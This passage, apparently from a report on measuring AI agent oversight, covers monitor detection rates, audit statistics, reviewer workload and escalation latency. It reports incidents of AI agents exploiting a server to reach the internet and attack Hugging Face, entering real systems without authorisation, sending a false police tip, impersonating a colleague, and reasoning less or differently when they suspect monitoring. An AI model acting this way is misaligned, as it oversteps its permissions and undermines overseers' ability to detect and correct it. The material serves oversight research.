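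In the running example, the monitor passes 94,810 actions a day, of which 1.9 are harmful. Experts who audited 1,000 of them would have about a 2% chance of finding even one. Suppose they find none. By the rule of three, up to 0.3% of unflagged actions could still be harmful, which would be 284 a day. The monitor flags 7.6 harmful actions a day, so its detection rate could be as low as:

7.6 ÷ (7.6 + 284) ≈ 2.6%

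An audit of 1,000 actions can therefore find nothing harmful even if the monitor misses 97% of the harm. To support a detection rate of 80%, the auditors would need to check about 150,000 unflagged actions and find nothing harmful. At a true rate of one in 50,000, they would probably find some harmful actions.

Audits become practical when they concentrate on risky actions. If 2,000 unflagged actions a day involve production data, finding no harm in a sample of 1,000 from a month of these actions puts an upper limit of about six a day on the harmful ones missed. The organisation can take a larger sample where the stakes are highest, but it should keep a small one everywhere else because the monitor and the people choosing the risky categories may have the same blind spots. Auditors also miss things, so even these limits are optimistic.

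| Method | Source of the harmful cases | Main bias | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded tests | People or models write them | Cases may be unlike real harm | Rare disasters, regular comparisons |
| Replays | Past incidents | Includes only what somebody noticed | Checking that known failures stay fixed |
| Random audits | Real traffic the monitor passed | Too few harmful cases to find | Discovering kinds of harm nobody listed |

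The methods make up for some of one another's weaknesses. When an audit finds a new kind of harm, the organisation can write seeded tests based on it and measure how often the monitor catches that kind of harm.

### How precise a small test is

A monitor that catches 45 of 50 planted cases has a measured detection rate of 90%. Chance alone makes that figure uncertain. One standard way to calculate a 95% range, the Wilson interval, uses the measured rate p, the number of cases n, and z = 1.96:

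range = [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.9 and n = 50, the part before the ± sign is 0.938, the part after it is 0.092, and the divisor is 1.077, which gives a range of about 79% to 96%.

In the running example, a monitor with a 79% detection rate would miss two of the harmful actions it reads each day, while one with a 96% rate would miss 0.4. The test therefore cannot distinguish between two monitors when one misses five times as many harmful actions as the other.

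The range narrows slowly as cases are added. If a monitor catches 450 of 500 cases, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate is 87% to 92%. An organisation needs about 200 cases in each quarter to have an 80% chance of seeing a statistically significant difference when the detection rate falls from 90% to 80% from one quarter to the next.

The same reasoning applies to OpenAI's 79.6%. If OpenAI scored each incident once and counted them equally, that figure could come from as few as 49 incidents, with 39 flagged. The range would then be 66% to 89%. With 500 incidents, it would be about 76% to 83%.

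Like the rule of three, these calculations assume independent cases, so fifty versions of one database deletion would provide much less evidence than fifty varied cases. A test with five cases of each of ten kinds of harm gives a better estimate of overall detection, but very little information about any one kind. A monitor that catches all five cases of leaked passwords could still have a true detection rate below 60% for such leaks, since the Wilson range for five out of five starts at 57%.

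### What GovAI wants companies to report

Customers and regulators have to rely on what companies publish. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, examines what companies have published about offline monitoring, the review of an agent's actions after it has taken them. GovAI knew of only two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, that had published anything about their offline monitoring, and concluded that outsiders could not judge how well either system worked.

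It criticizes Anthropic for not reporting how many flagged synthetic attacks reach a human reviewer. Synthetic attacks are constructed records of an agent doing something harmful. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag them, but later filters can discard a flagged record before anyone sees it. If a monitor flagged 90% of synthetic attacks and the filters kept 70% of those, the 90% figure would be accurate for the monitor, but only 63% of the attacks would reach a reviewer.

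OpenAI had reported that its monitor flagged every record that employees had independently flagged. GovAI points out that this shows little if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. A perfect score on easy cases doesn't show where the monitor begins to fail. OpenAI's October figures are more informative because the monitor scored 79.6%, so the incidents must include some difficult ones.

GovAI makes five recommendations, which correspond closely to the steps of containment.

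| GovAI's recommendation | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Report the share of model outputs that are monitored, for each type of deployment | Coverage, with separate denominators |
| Report the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review | Detection by the whole system, after every filter |
| Report the share of those that reviewers escalate | Reviewers' own accuracy |
| Report the time between an attack and its detection | Delay |
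| Make synthetic attacks similar to the real attacks a company might face | Whether the second and third figures mean anything |

The list is good, and a company that followed it would separately estimate several steps that companies now tend to treat as one. But none of its five recommendations covers how many alerts the system produces. A company could raise the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review by sending far more of everything to human review, which would leave reviewers less time for each case. The third recommendation would reveal this problem only if the company tested reviewers under their normal workload. Publishing the daily number of alerts alongside the detection rate would fix this omission.

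Publishing coverage in detail could be risky, because a precise list of unwatched systems would be useful to a person or model with bad intentions, and future models may learn from public text. Publishing percentages for broad types of deployment is much less risky, and a company can give the details to an outside evaluator in confidence.

### Whether test cases resemble real ones

GovAI's fifth recommendation is the hardest to follow. The main objection to detection rates is that nobody knows how to check whether a company has followed this recommendation. Real attempts at serious sabotage by AI agents are rare or unknown, so there is little to compare the test cases with.

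The choice of test cases can greatly change a monitor's measured miss rate. *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (Griffin, Makins and colleagues, 2026) reports that one monitor's rate ranged from 0.5% to 23% depending on how the researchers produced the cases. At those rates, the organisation in the running example would miss between one harmful action every three weeks and two a day. Adding more cases of the same kind would not help, because it would only make the estimate more precise for that kind of case.

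Constructed cases can be unrealistically easy or hard to detect. A planted record may contain clues that it is artificial, and a monitor may respond to those clues instead of the harm. The people who wrote the cases may also have tried much harder to make them difficult than any current agent would, in which case the monitor would do better in real use than in the test.

One partial check is to mix planted records with ordinary ones and ask people, or a separate model, to pick out the planted ones. If they do no better than chance, the planted records look like normal traffic, though they may not look like real attacks. A set that fails the check is clearly unsuitable. An organisation can also produce planted records in several ways and report the lowest detection rate alongside the average.

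Agents' suspicions that they are being tested or watched create another difficulty. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技. The same article reports an OpenAI finding that agents write noticeably less reasoning when told they are being monitored.

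The 96% figure measures how often the model considered that it might be in a test, not whether it believed this or acted differently as a result. A comparison with ordinary work would also help. If the model considered the possibility just as often while fixing real bugs, its suspicion would not distinguish tests from real use. If it seldom did so, the test may be measuring behaviour specific to tests.

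An agent's suspicion that it is being tested can affect any test in which it acts, including staged sabotage and replays that rebuild a situation. It cannot affect old records of real work, where the agent has already acted, or random audits of ordinary traffic. These records and audits therefore show the most realistic behaviour, but they contain too few cases or too many obvious ones. Seeded tests can provide as many cases as needed, but evaluators have to assume that the cases are realistic.

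OpenAI says in its July article that test conditions "will never perfectly match" those of actual use, and gives this as a reason to begin with limited, monitored deployment. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests, adversarial audits, and monitoring during training and deployment, and discusses where each falls short.

### What a measured rate supports

Suppose the organisation in the running example plants 50 cases in November and its monitor flags 45. The organisation can fairly report that, with the current agents and 190 alerts a day, the monitor caught 90% of planted cases of these kinds, with a range of 79% to 96%. To claim that the monitor catches 90% of its agents' harmful actions, it would also need an argument that the planted cases resemble real ones and an adjustment for the traffic that the monitor does not read.

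If one monitor does much better than another on the same cases with the same number of alerts, the organisation has a good reason to use it. Unrealistic cases could reverse the ranking, but they are more likely to shift both scores together. Regular tests can also show whether a monitor has got worse, for example after somebody changes the format of the logs.

A detection rate applies to one pairing of monitor and agent, so it no longer applies when either changes. AISI uses the word monitorability for the extent to which monitors can catch a given AI system. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind AISI's article, found that some of the properties monitorability depends on were weakening faster than the researchers had expected. For instance, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong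 competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working, as 凤凰网科技 reports. The limit for models AISI had tested earlier was about six minutes. A monitor can read every word such a model writes, but those words reveal less of the model's thinking than they would have a year before, so the monitor's coverage would look unchanged while its detection rate fell.

AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out. But its *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new, with poorly understood effectiveness and limits. An organisation should therefore repeat its seeded tests on each new model, instead of reusing the old detection rate, before giving that model the permissions its predecessor had.

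Bad test results are easier to trust than good ones, because a high score might only reflect easy or artificial cases. Before anyone can rely on a high score, it needs an argument that the cases are realistic. A low score on easy cases needs much less support. If a monitor fails to flag a planted record of an agent openly deleting the customer database, the organisation has found a fault it can fix that week.

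## Reviewer bandwidth

Reviewer bandwidth is the number of cases people can examine per day at a stated accuracy. In the running example, people have to open 190 alerts a day and decide which show real harm.

The definition includes accuracy because anyone can review faster by reading less. An organisation can measure the trade-off by giving one reviewer seeded tests at different speeds. The catch rates below are invented, and the last column assumes that 4% of alerts are real, as in the running example.

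| Alerts reviewed a day | Minutes per alert | Catch rate | Real cases caught a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 92% | 0.74 |
| 30 | 12 | 90% | 1.08 |
| 40 | 9 | 78% | 1.25 |
| 50 | 7.2 | 60% | 1.20 |

This reviewer has a bandwidth of 30 alerts a day at a 90% catch rate. If alerts would otherwise go unread, the reviewer finds more harm at 40 a day than at 30. At 50 a day, the reviewer finds less harm despite reviewing more alerts. A full account would also state how often the reviewer mistakes harmless actions for harmful ones.

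Neither headcount nor the number of approvals measures reviewer bandwidth, though both are easier to report. A team of eight may have two people on leave and three who do not know the system the agents are changing. Approval counts are worse, because a reviewer who approves everything unread will have the highest total.

### Review load

Review load compares the work with the time available for it:

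review load = reviewer hours needed ÷ reviewer hours available

If each of the 190 alerts takes 12 minutes, the team needs 38 hours a day. A reviewer may have six usable hours after meetings and breaks, so six reviewers supply 36 hours and the load is 1.06. They fall ten alerts further behind every day, so 300 are waiting after 30 days. Two more reviewers would raise the supply to 48 hours and lower the load to 0.79.

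A load of 0.79 leaves a fifth of the reviewers' time free, which a manager might want to cut. But alerts arrive irregularly, and free time is what lets the team catch up after several arrive at once. For a single reviewer, with alerts arriving at random and review times that vary widely, the standard result is:

average wait = average review time × load ÷ (1 − load)

As the load approaches 1, the divisor approaches zero and the wait rises steeply. With 12-minute reviews, the average wait is 12 minutes at a load of 0.5, 108 minutes at 0.9 and nearly 20 hours at 0.99.

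A team that shares one queue does better than this, because the next alert goes to whoever is free first. The table applies the team version of the formula to the eight reviewers, assuming that alerts arrive during working hours.

| Alerts a day | Load | Average wait before review |
|---|---|---|
| 190 | 0.79 | 3 minutes |
| 209 | 0.87 | 7 minutes |
| 228 | 0.95 | 25 minutes |
| 235 | 0.98 | 67 minutes |
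| 240 | 1.00 | Grows without limit |

If the number of alerts rises by a fifth, the wait becomes eight times as long, although the team can still keep up. Real waits would be longer, because agents also work at night and one faulty agent can set off dozens of related alerts in a few minutes.

An overloaded team may have no visible queue because its reviewers can rush. The six reviewers could clear all 190 alerts by spending 11 minutes and 22 seconds on each instead of 12 minutes, and nobody would notice. If the number of alerts then doubled, they could still clear them all by spending under six minutes on each. An organisation that calculated the load from its reviewers' recent speed would conclude that they were coping. It should instead calculate the load from the time a review takes at the stated accuracy.

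### Rare targets

People are worse at finding things that they seldom see. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target and varied how often one was present. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, as *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts. This may be partly because people get used to answering "nothing there" and begin to answer too quickly, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

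Trained professionals also miss rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. Breast cancer screening is an extreme case of low prevalence, with three or four cancers for every 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

In the running example, 7.6 of the 190 alerts are real, or 4%. Reviewers who missed 7% of those would catch 7.1 a day, while reviewers who missed 30% would catch 5.3. These figures are only illustrative, because reading a record of an agent's actions for 12 minutes is different from searching an image. Halving the false alerts would lower the eight reviewers' load from 0.79 to 0.41. It would also raise the share of real alerts from 4% to 8%, which would help reviewers miss fewer of them if rarity has a similar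 effect on reading.

Obvious remedies have mostly failed. *Individual differences* describes seven that Wolfe's group tried in later experiments, such as pairing searchers and forcing people to answer more slowly. Only bursts of frequent targets, during which people learned whether they had answered correctly, improved detection, and they also led people to raise more false alarms.

### Planting false alerts

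Airports use a method called threat image projection to measure whether screeners miss rare targets. X-ray software sometimes adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's real bag. After the screener responds, the screen shows that the threat was fictional. The software records the response, so the airport learns what share of these threats each screener catches during ordinary work.

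An organisation can test its reviewers in the same way by adding fake alerts to their queue. These go straight to the reviewers, so they test them separately from the monitor. A record planted to test the monitor reaches a reviewer only if the monitor flags it.

Ten fake alerts a day would raise the eight reviewers' load from 0.79 to 0.83 and give about 37 results per reviewer each month. That is enough to identify someone who misses half of them, but too few to rank two good reviewers. Soon after each decision, reviewers should learn whether the alert was fake. This would stop them from acting on a fake, and feedback was part of the one remedy that worked in Wolfe's experiments.

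The fakes would also raise the share of harmful alerts from 4% to 9%. If people search better when targets are more common, the test would raise the catch rate it measures. Reviewers might then catch more of the real cases too, as long as fakes are still being added.

Evidence for that benefit is mixed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* examines inserting extra targets, but notes that the problem has been hard to fix in earlier research. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve detection beyond what screening each case twice achieved. Reviewing every alert twice would raise the eight reviewers' load to 1.58, so an organisation could probably do this only for the most serious alerts. Fake alerts add less work, and they are worth using as a measurement even if they do not improve detection.

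### How people review agents' work

Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers save time on review in several ways besides trusting tests. They judged an agent's work by the plan it had written beforehand, skimmed its summaries, and relied on it in areas they knew little about. They rarely watched an agent as it worked. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, when these developers mostly gave agents small tasks, so skipping live monitoring probably did little harm, though it would be riskier for a task that runs for hours.

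Corrections also take up reviewers' time. When a developer asked an agent to fix one mistake, the agent might change other parts of the code, so the developer had to read everything again. A plan based on the number of cases will underestimate the work if many cases need two or three reviews.

The coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues suggests what careful review looks like. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone on fixing the defect, so the gap does not prove that another five minutes would have helped those who missed it. Participants also spent 62% of the time without typing on tasks where they fixed the defect, compared with 43% where they did not, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Software that scored reviewers by their keystrokes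 would rate them as less engaged on the tasks where they fixed the defect.

Participants' alertness seemed to fade quickly. Some tasks contained an obvious error that made the supplied checks fail. Participants fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came in the next task, but in only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, so the researchers call the result suggestive. If it holds up, a reviewer who has just seen a run of harmless actions is less likely to catch the next harmful one.

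Time per case also depends on how far back a reviewer has to read. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had an AI model trace the errors in 95 failed agent runs. The median error occurred 18% of the way through the run, long before the failure became visible. They also describe an agent that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent its remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. A reviewer who read only the end of that record would see the delay but miss the renamed account.

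### How much review an agent needs

An agent that can tell when it is likely to be wrong needs less human review. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested 16 AI systems on 750 audits of patient records, such as deciding whether a patient developed kidney injury after a scan. Each system stated its confidence in its answer. The researchers accepted answers above a confidence threshold and assigned the rest to human review, then calculated:

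reliability = share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers + share reviewed × accuracy of reviewed answers

They chose a threshold for each system on half of the cases and checked it on the other half. The target was 76% reliability.

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Share needing human review | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Estimated reliability with review | 82.8% | 85.6% |
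| Lowest reviewer accuracy that would meet the target | 80.5% | 67.7% |

The two systems were almost equally accurate, but Sonnet 5's confidence was a better guide to which answers were wrong. At 1,000 audits a day and 12 minutes per review, GPT-5.4 would need 78 hours of human review a day and Sonnet 5 would need 59. A buyer who compared only the accuracy scores would miss this difference, which is about three full-time reviewers.

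Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would get 90% of these cases right, but no person reviewed them for the study. That assumption matters less for Sonnet 5, which would still meet the target with much worse reviewers. The comparison between systems is also rough, because some systems use only a few confidence levels, which leaves few thresholds to choose from. Two other systems with identical accuracy needed review on 61.9% and 33.9% of cases, and the one that needed more had the more informative confidence scores.

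A fixed 90% also ignores any effect of workload on reviewers. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer who tires. The reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a capacity of C reviews, then becomes less reliable:

reliability = 1 − 0.02 × (reviews so far − C), but never below 0.2

When C is 25, the reviewer is 60% reliable by the 45th review and 20% reliable from the 65th onwards. Turan ran this model on 125 agent actions that an automatic guard had scored for risk. The guard allowed actions that scored below a threshold and sent the others to the reviewer.

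| Capacity (C) | Best share to send for review | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending everything for review is worse in each case, because the reviewer uses up attention on safe actions and has little left for dangerous ones that come later. This result comes from a simulation and follows from its assumption about tiredness. The simulated reviewer starts out perfect and never recovers during the run. Two-thirds of the 125 actions were dangerous, whereas only 4% of the alerts in the running example are real. The simulation shows that extra review can do harm if people tire in roughly this way, but its percentages are no guide to how much review a real team should do.

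An organisation could cheaply test whether reviewers stay equally accurate throughout a shift by planting fake alerts at random times of day. If reviewers caught 90% of the fake alerts planted in their first hour and 60% of those planted in their last, the organisation could shorten their shifts or stop sending them the least suspicious alerts.

### What to record

Four quantities together give a reasonable picture of whether reviewers are coping.

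| Quantity | What to report | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Queue age | Age of the oldest unread alert, and the share older than a set limit, by severity | A short queue may mean that people are rushing |
| Time per case | Typical time and the fastest tenth of reviews, by type of case | A long review may mean careful reading or an interruption |
| Override rate | Share of the agent's proposed actions that reviewers reject, or of the monitor's flags that they dismiss | A low rejection rate may mean good agents or inattentive reviewers |
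| Seeded errors caught | Share of planted cases that reviewers catch, by reviewer, type and time of day | Planted cases may be easier than real ones |

The override rate is the hardest to interpret alone. In the running example, perfect reviewers would dismiss 96% of the monitor's flags, because 96% are false alerts. Reviewers who dismissed every flag unread would have a similar override rate, 100%. Seeded errors would distinguish the two groups, because the perfect reviewers would catch all of them and the others would catch none.

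Reviewers' ratings of their own checking are of some use if the organisation compares each person's ratings only with that person's other ratings. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, 16 participants caught one hidden defect and missed another. They rated their checking nearly a point higher on a five-point scale for the defect they caught. Differences between people's ratings did not reliably match differences in how much checking they did.

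An organisation should also decide in advance which results would make it act. It might add reviewers or reduce the agents' work if the load stays above 0.85 for a week, if a serious alert goes unread for a day, or if the catch rate falls below 80%. These numbers are examples, and the right load limit depends on team size. At a load of 0.87, the average wait is 7 minutes for the eight reviewers but about 80 minutes for a specialist working alone.

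The organisation should calculate load separately for each kind of expertise, because an overloaded specialist is easy to overlook in the team's overall figure. If 40 of the 190 daily alerts concern database permissions and only one reviewer understands them, that person has eight hours of work to do in six, even though the team's overall load is 0.79.

### Reviewers who cannot judge the work

A reviewer may have plenty of time and still be unable to tell whether an action is harmful. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, Python beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. One participant said, "I understood the expected output but not all of the implementation", and accepted the code after running some tests.

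The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed behaved similarly. One had to trust an agent's use of an unfamiliar software library. Another read every line of a feature written in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, found that the code looked legitimate, and released it. An organisation that measured time per case would probably have rated that review highly.

For cases like these, the reviewer's bandwidth at any useful accuracy is zero, and extra hours will not raise it. Seeded tests can expose the problem if the organisation reports results by subject, since an overall catch rate of 85% could include a rate of only 20% for cryptography. Reviewers should also be able to answer "I can't judge this" without penalty. If they often give this answer in a subject, the organisation needs an expert in it, or should not let agents act there until it has one.

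### AI assistance and loss of skill

An AI assistant could summarise each alert, group duplicates and point to the suspicious steps. If this cut the average review from 12 minutes to 8, six reviewers could handle the 190 alerts at a load of 0.70. Without the assistant, the organisation would need nine reviewers to reach the same load.

Assistance may improve accuracy too. Wang and colleagues found that in 72% of failed runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In most of those runs, no agent acted on it. A separate AI model that searched for such contradictions could show a reviewer where to look. Asking the agent that did the work to check itself would be less useful. Several participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study did this in general terms, and their requests often failed to test the requirement that the code had broken.

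The best evidence on how AI assistance affects people comes from colonoscopy. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites an analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found at least one adenoma in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without it. Zhou's hospital tried one such system and saw no improvement.

Zhou mainly discusses a 2025 study of how well 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres worked without AI. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of unassisted examinations in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of unassisted examinations in the three months after. They may have come to depend on the AI to notice growths.

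However, the patients in the two periods differed, and the study did not report how long doctors spent looking. The total number of colonoscopies also rose from 795 to 1,382, which Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested as another possible cause, according to Science Media Centre Spain (2025). The drop could therefore be at least partly due to the heavier workload.

A later trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The table shows how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

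| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI clearly helped only the inexperienced doctors, and neither group did significantly worse once it was removed. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI in some of their other examinations, so the effect on them may have been temporary. Even a temporary effect would matter to an organisation whose reviewers use an assistant every day, since their situation is closer to that of the Polish doctors. The trial had only 13 doctors, so it could also have missed a small decline.

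AI assistance looks worth trying for an overloaded team, as long as the organisation tests it. To do so, the organisation can assign alerts at random to assisted or unassisted review and compare catch rates as well as speed. Some of the planted alerts should come with a wrong summary, to show whether reviewers still read the record. Reviewers should also keep handling a random tenth of alerts without help, so that the organisation can regularly measure how well they work unaided. In the running example, this would raise the six reviewers' load only from 0.70 to 0.74.

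## Escalation latency

Escalation latency, the time from a harmful action to a decision by someone with authority to act on it, has three parts:

escalation latency = action to flag + flag to human attention + attention to decision

The first part of escalation latency depends on when the monitor reads the agent's work. A monitor that checks only finished sessions cannot flag anything until the session ends. The second part depends on working hours and queues. The third covers the time a reviewer needs to understand the case and reach somebody who can stop the agent.

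In the running example, suppose the monitor raises a flag 25 minutes after a harmful action. The eight reviewers work from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. and reach a new alert in three minutes. A review takes 12 minutes, and finding a manager with the authority to act takes another 20.

| Part | Flagged at 11 a.m. | Flagged at midnight |
|---|---|---|
| Action to flag | 25 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Flag to human attention | 3 minutes | 9 hours |
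| Attention to decision | 32 minutes | 32 minutes |
| Total | 1 hour | 9 hours 57 minutes |

Halving the review time would save six minutes in both cases, while adding a night reviewer would save almost nine hours in the second. An organisation that recorded only the total time would not know which change to pay for.

Measuring escalation latency requires deciding when the clock starts and stops. O'Reilly's *Using Incident Metrics to Improve SRE at Scale* explains that engineers who run online services often start the clock when customers first feel the effects of a problem, even if no monitor has detected the problem. That is too late for AI agents. If an agent switches off a database's backups, customers may feel nothing until somebody needs one, so the clock should start when the agent acts.

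Escalation latency should be measured until somebody recognises the problem and decides what to do. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that human reviewers dismissed some warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, which left those environments in use for longer than they should have been. If the measurement ended when a reviewer dismissed a warning, a hasty mistake would be recorded as a fast response.

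### Latency and the time harm takes

A latency of one hour is excellent for some harms and useless for others. The useful quantity is the chance that the decision comes before the damage:

chance of deciding in time = P(latency < time the harm takes)

The time the harm takes runs from the action to the point where a decision can no longer prevent most of the damage.

Suppose the agents in the running example work evenly around the clock. Of the harmful actions that the monitor flags and the reviewers recognise, a third are flagged during the reviewers' shift and have a latency of one hour. The other two-thirds wait up to 16 hours for the shift to begin, so their latency is between one and 17 hours. The average latency across all these actions is 6.3 hours.

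The harm an agent causes can be slow or fast. If an agent switches off the backups, the last good copy expires after seven days. If an agent emails a customer list to a stranger, the harm takes seconds. The table adds an intermediate case, in which an agent publishes an access key and a thief starts using it three hours later.

| Harm | Time it takes | Chance of deciding in time | Chance with reviewers at night too |
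|---|---|---|---|
| Last backup expires | 7 days | 100% | 100% |
| Thief uses a published key | 3 hours | 42% | 100% |
| Stranger receives a customer list | Seconds | 0% | 0% |

The 42% consists of all the flags raised during the shift and those raised in the last two of the 16 hours before it (1/3 + 2/3 × 2/16). Night reviewers would cut the average latency from 6.3 hours to one hour but would help with only one of these three harms. The 100% figures are unrealistically high because the example gives every review the same length, while real review times vary.

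The time a harm takes also varies, and using the average can mislead. Suppose thieves find half of published keys within 30 minutes and the other half after nine hours. With only day reviewers, the organisation would decide in time for none of the first group and 67% of the second, or 33% overall. Using the average of 4.75 hours instead would give 49%.

### How long discovery took in recent cases

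On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an invented tip about an unsolved homicide to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic had set the model to carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The model's instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and entering personal data, but not submitting forms. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days later, and told the police on October 7 or 8. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

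The tip did little damage because it was marked as spam and never reached investigators. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this and similar cases as having had minimal real-world impact. That seems fair, but Anthropic's own oversight did not keep the impact small. A detective who believed the tip could have wasted weeks on it before Anthropic knew it existed.

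OpenAI was faster to recognise its part in the Hugging Face break-in, though it reportedly still took a week, according to Stimson (2026), in *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*. The trouble had started much earlier. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack against Hugging Face*, reconstructs the events from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference:

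- **May 26:** agents in training exploited an internal software server to gain indirect access to the internet.
- **June 26:** agents found a flaw that let them run commands on that server.
- **July 4:** the agents' activity overloaded the server and caused an outage. OpenAI then revoked the stolen credentials and fixed the flaw.

OpenAI took 39 days to shut off the access, and an outage prompted it to act. It learned that it was responsible for the Hugging Face attack when it asked for some credentials to be revoked and was told they already had been, because the attacker had used them.

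Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the company missed and failed to act on several warning signs. Missing a sign and failing to act on it are different delays. Better monitoring can help when nobody noticed a sign, but if staff saw it and did nothing, the delay came between noticing the sign and deciding what to do.

In March 2026, OpenAI said that higher-severity cases found by its internal coding monitor went to human review within 30 minutes. The monitor was not running in the July evaluation. Where it does run, the delay between damage and review depends on when the 30 minutes begin. If they begin at the end of a session, damage an agent does in the first minute of a six-hour session could go unreviewed for nearly six and a half hours.

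The longest of these delays was at Anthropic. In July 2026, after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity evaluations and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The search missed a set of records, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Staff came across them in August while collecting material for METR, and found a fourth incident, which dated from January.

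A case at Meta went better. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) report in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* that an internal agent exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours in March before anyone caught it.

| Case | Time to discovery |
|---|---|
| Meta agent exposes data | 2 hours |
| OpenAI recognises its part in the Hugging Face break-in | About a week |
| Claude sends a false tip to the police | 72 days |
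| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 enters a real system | 6 to 8 months |

Companies and journalists publicise unusual cases, so these four are a poor guide to the typical delay, but they show how much delays vary. Two hours might be slow for a data leak, since someone can copy exposed data in minutes, but it would be quick enough to save the backups in the running example.

### Why average latency misleads

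Average escalation latency may be a poor basis for making decisions or spotting trends. Davidovič reached this conclusion about similar averages, such as mean time to recovery, which companies that run online services have long used to measure how quickly they restore a service after an incident. In *Incident Metrics in SRE*, a report published by Google, he tested these averages with Monte Carlo simulations, which draw random samples many times to see how much a result varies by chance.

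The main difficulty is that a few incidents last far longer than the rest. Slides published by USENIX, a computing association, reproduce durations from Davidovič's report that show this pattern at three companies, with 798, 350 and 2,186 incidents.

Suppose an organisation has 100 incidents a year. Half end within an hour, but one in twenty lasts about 12 hours or more. If the durations follow a lognormal curve, a common model for skewed data, the average is about three hours. Even if nothing changes from one year to the next, there is about a 40% chance that the average will fall by at least 10%, and a manager who had just bought a new alerting tool would probably credit the tool. If responses did become 10% faster, there would still be about a 40% chance that the average would rise.

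The median, the latency that half of cases fall below, is less sensitive to a few huge values. It is only a modest improvement, because in this example it would still have about a 35% chance of falling by a tenth with no real change. The median also doesn't show how slow the slowest cases are, and these may do the most damage. An organisation should also report a high percentile, such as the time within which 95% of cases get a decision.

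Undiscovered harm creates a more serious problem because it has no recorded latency. If Anthropic had averaged its discovery times at the end of July, the January incident would have been missing. Finding it in August would have raised the average, even though finding it was an improvement. A company can keep its average low by never looking for old incidents.

Planted cases avoid this problem because the organisation knows how many it planted. For example, it could plant 100 and record when each one gets a decision.

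| Time to decision | Planted cases |
|---|---|
| Within an hour | 45 |
| Between an hour and a day | 25 |
| More than a day | 10 |
| Never | 20 |

Of the 100 cases, 20 never got a decision and so have no recorded latency. Among the other 80, 56% got a decision within an hour, so the recorded median is under an hour. But that is only 45% of all 100 cases, so the true median is over an hour. The 90th percentile for all cases is undefined because only 80% ever got a decision.

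The best figure to report is the share of all planted cases that got a decision within a time limit suited to the harm. Cases the monitor missed already lower this share, so multiplying it by the detection rate would count them twice.

For real incidents, the organisation can search old records again. After finding the January case, Anthropic scanned about 481 million records for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is reassuring about incidents involving internet access, but the search was not designed to find other kinds of harm.

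### Unannounced drills

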